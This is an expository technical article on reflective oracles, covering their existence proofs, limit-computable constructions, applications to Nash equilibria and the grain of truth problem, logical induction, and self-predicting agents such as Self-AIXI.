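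Other programs can find M's probability by querying the oracle at different thresholds. The oracle answers 1 for 0.5, 0 for 0.75, 0 for 0.625 and 1 for 0.5625, which places eval(M) between 0.5625 and 0.625. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of binary search to recover the probability to any precision. If a threshold equals the probability, the oracle's answer may be random, but either answer leaves the probability at an end of the remaining interval.

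### The existence proof

The proof that a reflective oracle exists treats query and eval as two lists of unknown numbers. Each point of the domain assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each question and each machine, and for most points these numbers are inconsistent with each other. The domain is a product of countably many unit intervals, so it is convex and, in the product topology, compact. The map f sends a point (query, eval) to the set of all points (query′, eval′) that satisfy two groups of conditions.

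The first group concerns the oracle's answers. The value of query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and unrestricted if eval(M) = p.

The second group concerns the machines. Fallenstein and colleagues count a machine's working memory as part of its description, so a machine that has run for one step is simply another machine. The condition on eval′(M) depends on what M does first:

- If M takes a deterministic step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
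- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′).
- If M halts, eval′(M) is 1 if the output is 1, 0 if the output is 0, and unrestricted if the output is anything else.
- If M asks the oracle about (K, p) and becomes N after answer 0 and N′ after answer 1, then eval′(M) = (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q = query(K, p).

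For the machine that asks about (M, 0.6), suppose the states after answers 0 and 1 already have the right values, 0.7 and 0.2. If query(M, 0.6) = 0.5 and eval(M) = 0.65, then f requires query′(M, 0.6) = 1 and eval′(M) = 0.45, so the point is not fixed. If query(M, 0.6) = 0.2 and eval(M) = 0.6, then f allows any value for query′(M, 0.6) and requires eval′(M) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so both numbers can stay the same.

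Each condition either fixes one coordinate or lets it range over all of [0,1]. The set f(query, eval) is therefore a non-empty box with some sides of length zero, and a box is convex.

The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of points converges to (query, eval) and points chosen from their images converge to (query′, eval′), the second limit is in the image of the first. Each condition on eval′ is an equation built from sums and products of a few coordinates, so it still holds in the limit. If eval(M) > p at the limit, then eval(M) > p at all sufficiently late points of the sequence, so their chosen images have query′(M, p) = 1, and the limit does too. The case eval(M) < p is similar, and if eval(M) = p there is nothing to check. The infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, where query and eval satisfy all the conditions on query′ and eval′.

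### Machines that never halt

Eval has its own coordinates, even though the oracle's answers already determine how every machine behaves, because the probability that M outputs 1 can jump as those answers change. Suppose M calls the oracle on the same question until it gets the answer 1, and then outputs 1. If each call returns 1 with probability 1/n, M is certain to output 1 eventually. In the limit the calls never return 1, so M runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0. If f were defined by running M with the given oracle and comparing the probability of output 1 with p, it would require the answer 1 to the question (M, 0.5) for every n but the answer 0 at the limit, so its graph would not be closed.

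With eval as a coordinate, the condition for this machine is eval′(M) = (1 − q) · eval(M) + q, where q is the probability that a call returns 1. The right-hand side varies continuously with q. At a fixed point, eval(M) is 1 if q is positive and can be any value if q is 0.

*Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein 2015) introduced the pair of functions because an earlier version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 however the oracle behaves. Fallenstein describes eval as filling in probabilities for the output that a machine fails to produce.

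At a fixed point, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. After zero steps the bounds are 0 and 1, which always hold. If the bounds for t steps hold for every machine, then the bounds for t + 1 steps hold for M, because eval(M) is an average of eval over the machines that M may become after its first step. Letting t go to infinity gives the stated bounds. For a machine that is certain to output 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal, so eval(M) is its probability of outputting 1 and the oracle is reflective.

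Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. Its eval lies from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below the machine's eval and 0 for every threshold above it, as if the machine always halted. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) builds this cutoff into the definition of a reflective oracle and uses it to turn any machine's incomplete output probabilities into a proper probability distribution.

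The oracle's answers do not reveal whether a machine halts. If they did, a machine could ask whether it runs forever, then halt if the answer was yes and run forever if it was no.

### One call makes an agent

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by the consequences it would cause. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world with the agent's choice replaced by a, and let u be a utility function with values from 0 to 1. If the agent is unsure about the laws of physics, W can begin by picking a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that runs W(1) and W(0) and then outputs 1 with probability

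(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1, averaged over the world's randomness, exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent can therefore make a single call, O(E, 1/2), and use the answer as its action. In the paper's example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If utility is the amount divided by $20, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

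The agent gives the oracle a description of E instead of running E, so two agents can reason about each other without an endless regress. A simulated world may contain other agents of this kind, but each makes one oracle call and halts.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, let the winner's utility be 1 and the loser's 0, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the two players choose heads. The first player's expected utility is s₂ for heads and 1 − s₂ for tails, so its machine E₁ outputs 1 with probability s₂. The second player's machine E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would make the first player always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, so s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, the first would always choose tails and the second would always choose heads, so s₂ would be 1. So s₂ must be 1/2, which means the second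 player randomizes, using the oracle's random answers. It does this only when heads and tails give it equal expected utility, so s₁ is 1/2 too, and the first player's randomness also comes from the oracle.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 generalizes this to any number of players with two actions each. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions (E₁, 1/2), ..., (Eₙ, 1/2). The oracle is reflective on each question exactly when the corresponding player's strategy is a best reply, which means that an action with strictly higher expected utility must have probability 1 and a tie permits any mixture.

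These agents can also end up in the less attractive equilibria of game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Fallenstein confirmed to a reader in 2014 that the agents would defect, but added that this was not meant as a recommendation.

Conversely, every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this with a stronger form of the existence theorem. Given any oracle O and any set R of questions, there is an oracle that is reflective on R and matches O on all other questions. The only change to the proof is to hold query′(M, p) at O's value whenever (M, p) is outside R.

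Take an equilibrium in which player i chooses action 1 with probability sᵢ, and let O answer 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ. By Theorem 4.1, O is reflective on these n questions. Let R be the set of all other questions. The stronger theorem gives a new oracle that is reflective on R and answers the n questions as O does. The machines Eᵢ ask only those n questions, so their behaviour is also unchanged, and the new oracle is reflective on every question. For example, if both players want their coins to match, one reflective oracle makes both show heads, another makes both show tails, and a third makes both randomize evenly.

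### Building an oracle from a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also derive oracles from games when there are finitely many questions. Their Theorem 5.1 requires a set of n questions that is closed, meaning that the machines in it query the oracle only on questions from the set, and bounded, meaning that each machine makes at most B calls. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives an oracle that is reflective on the set.

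Each question (Mᵢ, pᵢ) has a main player, and the oracle will answer 1 with the same probability that this player chooses 1. The player receives pᵢ for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it receives, on average, the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1. It therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above pᵢ, 0 if below, and may mix if the two are equal.

A machine may ask the same question several times and needs an independent answer each time, but the main player makes only one choice. The game therefore includes B copy players for each main player, and an auxiliary player for each copy. A copy player scores 1 if it matches its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player scores 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability q and the copy does so with probability c. The auxiliary player then earns c(1 − q) on average by choosing 0 and (1 − c)q by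 choosing 1. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the auxiliary player must randomize at equilibrium, because the copy could match a fixed choice. It randomizes only if the two payoffs are equal, which implies c = q. The paper shows separately that c = q also holds when q is 0 or 1.

The machine that queries the oracle about (M, 0.6) needs three players, since n = B = 1. The main player gets a payoff of 0.6 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 0.7 if the copy chooses 0 and 0.2 if the copy chooses 1. At equilibrium, the main player and the copy both choose 1 with probability 0.2, as before.

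This proof needs only Nash's theorem for finite games, and any method of finding Nash equilibria will produce the oracle. The proof does not extend directly to the set of all questions, which is infinite and includes questions about machines with no limit on their number of calls.

### The two Kakutani proofs compared

The 2013 and 2015 proofs treat a threshold the same way. The map f requires a single value, 0 or 1, on either side of the threshold and leaves the value free exactly at it. The 2013 sentence "my probability is below 0.3" corresponds to the machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3). This machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the same probability that ℙ gives the sentence. The oracle answers "at most 0.3" 30% of the time and "at least 0.3" 70% of the time, which matches how ℙ divides its probability between values just under and just over 0.3.

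The freedom enters the 2013 proof indirectly, through the open intervals in the reflection principle, and the proof needs models of a theory to show that f(Q) is not empty. In the 2015 proof, the conditions on query′ do not restrict its value when eval(M) = p, and f's values are clearly non-empty.

The oracle also avoids a small error in ℙ, which assigns probability 1 to the false sentence "my probability is below 1". The corresponding machine M outputs 1 − O(M, 1). M must output 1 with probability 1, so the oracle must always answer 0 to (M, 1). That answer means only that M outputs 1 with probability at most 1, which is true.

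ℙ assigns probabilities to all sentences of its language, including those that quantify over infinitely many cases, while the oracle answers only questions about what machines output. A machine consults the oracle only finitely many times before producing an output, so if it outputs 1 with probability strictly above p, it still does so after any sufficiently small change in the oracle's probabilities. Questions about machines therefore automatically satisfy the openness condition that Fallenstein had to impose on sentences in 2014.

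## Computing the fixed points, choosing among them and using them

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no procedure for finding it. When the fixed point is a probability distribution over the sentences of arithmetic, no ordinary program can compute it, because coherence alone makes such a distribution uncomputable.

### Why a coherent distribution cannot be computable

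Suppose a program could compute ℙ(φ) to any precision for every sentence φ, where ℙ is coherent and assigns probability 1 to every axiom of Peano arithmetic. Then ℙ also assigns probability 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and probability 0 to every sentence they refute. Let S be a program that computes ℙ(φ) to within 0.1 and prints "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. S prints "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one.

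No such program exists. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "S prints 'no' when given G". If S prints "no", Peano arithmetic can prove this by following the computation step by step. It therefore proves G, so S should have printed "yes". If S prints "yes", Peano arithmetic can prove that in the same way and therefore refutes G, so S should have printed "no".

The next best thing is a limit-computable distribution. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, without ever indicating how close the current guess is. Anything computable with a halting oracle is limit-computable, because a program can imitate the oracle by running each machine it is asked about and answering "never halts" until that machine halts. Each answer changes at most once, so any finite set of answers is eventually right.

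### A distribution that reflects on its own definition

In the 2013 construction, P was a new symbol about which the theory T had no axioms. Christiano asked whether ℙ could instead be definable by a formula and satisfy the reflection principle for that formula. But T may prove things about the formula. Suppose T proves that the formula gives some sentence φ the value 0.5, and let Q(φ) be 0.2. A member of f(Q) would have to assign probability 1 both to the value being 0.5 and to the value lying between 0.1 and 0.3. This is impossible, so f(Q) is empty and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

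Sam Eisenstat and a co-author found a way round this in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015). Their formula describes a procedure that first searches for a proof in T refuting some finite description of the procedure's own output, such as "the first sentence gets a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the second between 0.8 and 0.9". If it finds such a proof, it outputs probabilities that fit the refuted description. Otherwise it outputs a fixed point of f.

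If T is consistent, the search never succeeds. If T refuted a description, T could also prove that the procedure finds the first such refutation and then behaves as the refuted description says, so T would both prove and refute that description. Since T refutes no finite description, the compactness theorem of logic implies that every f(Q) is non-empty, and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point for the second step.

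One version of the second step chooses a fixed point by minimizing the probability of the first sentence, then that of the second among the fixed points that remain, and so on. Defining this choice requires set theory. Another version needs only a halting oracle. It starts from axioms stating that a new symbol denotes a coherent distribution that satisfies the reflection principle for the formula. It then goes through all sentences in order, adding each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already added. The halting oracle can check consistency by determining whether a search for a proof of 0 = 1 ever stops. The resulting complete theory determines the probability of each sentence to any precision. Kakutani's theorem is still needed to show that the starting axioms are consistent.

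The drawback is that T can prove very little about the distribution. T cannot refute even an absurd description of it, so T cannot prove that the formula gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.9. ℙ itself assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability is below 0.9, as the reflection principle requires. Eisenstat and the co-author thought that T's weakness reduced the value of a definable ℙ, whose main potential use was to let an agent reason in T about its own probabilities. A commenter was less worried, since an agent could condition on particular facts it observes about ℙ, provided that ℙ does not already assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself. In any case, T could not prove that the formula defines a coherent distribution satisfying the reflection principle, because ℙ would then assign probability 1 to that claim, which no such distribution can do.

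### Searching for a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles are not computable either. If one were, a machine M could compute the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, 0.5), then output 0 if this is above one half and 1 otherwise. M would never randomize, so the oracle's answer would have to equal M's output with probability 1, but M outputs the opposite of the more likely answer.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They list all the questions and search through partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k covers the first k questions, and its probability of answering 1 to each is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

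The search tests a partial oracle by running the machines in those questions for at most k steps. When a machine asks a question that the partial oracle answers 1 with probability q, the test gives answer 1 probability q − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and answer 0 probability 1 − q − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. It discards the remaining probability, along with any run that doesn't finish within k steps or asks a question not yet covered. This gives a lower bound on the probability of each output. The partial oracle fails if, for some question (M, p), the bound for output 1 exceeds p but the answer is not certain to be 1, or the bound for output 0 exceeds 1 − p but the answer is not certain to be 0.

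The earlier machine M queries the oracle about (M, 0.6) and outputs 1 with probability 0.7 after answer 0 and 0.2 after answer 1. The oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2. At level 3 the candidates are multiples of 1/8. For the candidate 3/8, the test assigns probability 5/16 to answer 1 and 9/16 to answer 0. M then outputs 0 with probability at least 0.8 × 5/16 + 0.3 × 9/16 ≈ 0.419, which exceeds 1 − 0.6, so the candidate fails. If M finishes within three steps, only 1/8 and 1/4 pass. At level 5 only 6/32 and 7/32 pass (about 0.19 and 0.22).

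From each partial oracle that passes, the search moves to one at the next level that also passes and differs from it by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ on the questions they share. If there is none, it backtracks. For example, if a machine K outputs 1 after exactly 1,000 steps, the search may keep the wrong answer to (K, 0.5) as far as level 999, and must then return to the level where that question first appeared. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search abandons each level only finitely often. It eventually settles on an infinite sequence whose limit is a reflective oracle, although an observer could not tell whether it would backtrack again.

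Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive. It specifies a particular oracle, while the 2015 proof shows only that at least one exists. But the search could run out of options if there were no infinite sequence to find. The 2015 theorem rules this out because it guarantees a reflective oracle, and rounding that oracle's probabilities at each level gives such a sequence. Kakutani's theorem therefore still guarantees that the search succeeds.

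Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle may assign any probabilities to the outputs of machines that never halt. Some oracles therefore contain information that no convergent computation could produce.

### Which fixed point?

Let M be the machine that outputs O(M, 0.5). M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the answer, so eval(M) = query(M, 0.5). If both values are 1, the oracle's answer of 1 is correct. If both are 0, its answer of 0 is correct. If both are 0.5, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. These are the only three solutions, and Kakutani's theorem does not select one of them.

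The procedures that do select a fixed point do so arbitrarily. In the backtracking search, all three values pass the test for M, so the result depends on the order the search tries them in. Under the rule that minimizes the probability of the first sentence, then the second, the result depends on the order of the sentences. A truth-teller such as "my probability is above 0.3" gets probability 0 if it comes first and probability 1 if its negation comes first.

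In games, this arbitrariness creates a coordination problem. In the earlier game where both players want their coins to match, they always win if they share an oracle that makes both show heads, or one that makes both show tails. If the first player used the heads oracle and the second used the tails oracle, they would always lose. Each oracle would be right about machines that consult it, but each player's opponent would be consulting the other oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the shared oracle as a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They find the assumption more reasonable when an agent is modelling itself, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture.

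Sharing an oracle does not make the agents cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where every reflective oracle tells both players to defect.

### Predicting agents of equal power

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs, giving simpler programs more weight. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses a similar average to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Neither is computable, so neither is among the programs it averages over. AIXI therefore cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI.

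In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replaced the programs with machines that consult a reflective oracle. The weighted average over these machines is itself such a machine. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the three showed this by rejection sampling, in which a machine draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and uses it to generate a sequence. If the sequence disagrees with the observations so far, the machine starts again. Otherwise it outputs the sequence's next symbol.

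Solving the grain of truth problem also requires an average that belongs to the class it averages over. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

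Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider the class of strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts some best replies outside the class. Allowing all computable strategies does not help, since the best replies are generally uncomputable.

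The strategies that machines can compute with a given reflective oracle do form such a class. It contains every computable strategy and a weighted average of all its own members. An agent that believes its opponents follow this average can find a best reply by asking the oracle which action has the higher expected value, so its strategy is in the class too.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. The 2016 paper suggested that reflective oracles could meet their conditions but did not construct the class of strategies. It also claimed that players must know that the others are Bayesian, though this knowledge is unnecessary. The 2025 paper supplies the missing construction and proof.

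It also extends reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues make eval(M) a probability distribution over the outputs, because if each output were treated separately, an oracle could assign a probability of 0.9 to each of three outputs of a machine that never halts. The set of such distributions is compact and convex, so the conditions on eval′ can always be met, and the Kakutani argument still works.

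### Learning to play an equilibrium

In a repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves, Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs of this kind come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best reply that does not randomize. However, that reply may be outside the class, since a machine with the oracle cannot always tell an exact tie from a near one.

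In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a reason to think such convergence impossible. If every payoff changes by a small random real number, the probability that two actions have exactly equal value is 0. Rational players then never randomize, and in Matching Pennies they cannot learn to predict each other without exploiting what they learn. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's freedom to fill in missing outputs also affects the players' beliefs, and can make two actions exactly equal in value.

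Bayesian players may never reach an equilibrium if they do not know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players of Matching Pennies each begin almost certain that leaving a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads, but considers it too risky to try.

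Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. This produces enough exploration that, in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches 1. Limit-computable strategies are enough to achieve this. The players do not necessarily learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so their strategies may be poor in situations that never arise.

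### Logical induction uses Brouwer's theorem

A computable method can assign probabilities to sentences if it only has to become coherent in the limit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that revises its probabilities every day. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm is designed so that no trading strategy that a polynomial-time program can generate makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

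The algorithm combines these strategies into a single trader. Each day the algorithm has to set prices, but the trader's orders depend on them. Garrabrant and colleagues define a function that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The orders concern finitely many sentences and vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. At these prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit whichever sentences are true.

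On day n, the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. Some list must work, because prices close enough to the fixed point do, so the algorithm does not need the exact fixed point. The daily limits add up to $1, so the trader's total gain can never exceed that.

Kakutani's theorem is unnecessary because the traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. For the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.3", a trader who bought one share at any price below 0.3 and sold one at any other price would leave no fixed point. A continuous trader might instead buy 10 × (0.3 − x) shares at price x, selling when this is negative, which makes 0.3 the fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of such sentences, one for each day, the probabilities converge to 0.3.

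The algorithm also has a limited form of the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle blocks for proof-based agents. Roughly, on the condition that its later probability for a sentence will be above 0.95, its current probability for that sentence is at least about 0.95. The condition has to take effect gradually around 0.95, because with a sharp cutoff the guarantee would fail for sentences about the algorithm's own later probabilities. For example, "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.95" is false if that probability will be above 0.95. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

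### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its environment but treats its own actions as free choices. A variant called Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, also predicts its own future actions and chooses the current action that looks best given them. The original analysis assumed that the agent's strategy was among those it considered possible for itself. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes the agent's own.

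*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a Google-led team, extends self-prediction by having each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

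This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. The 2015 agents defect because they use causal decision theory, which holds the other player's probability of cooperating fixed. Reflective oracles are compatible with either theory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents may resemble each other because they have a common origin, like two AI systems built on the same base model. A prior that favours simple universes also favours universes with similar agents, because a shorter program can describe such agents together.

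Cooperation still depends on what the agents believe. With a reflective oracle, groups of these agents converge to approximate "subjective" equilibria, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including possibly mistaken beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

Meulemans and colleagues also use the infinite-dimensional Kakutani theorem to prove that a different kind of oracle exists. It answers questions only about a single predictor, the weighted average of all machines that use the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't fill in the missing outputs of machines that never halt. Filling them in can distort the average in ways unrelated to the machines' simplicity.

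In exchange, each machine must set a limit on its number of queries before it produces each bit of output. This limit excludes the earlier machine that repeats a question until it gets the answer 1, so output probabilities vary continuously with the oracle's answers. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so agents with the new oracle can only approximate it. Each such oracle also works for only one prior, while a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether fixing the prior leaves only one possible predictor.
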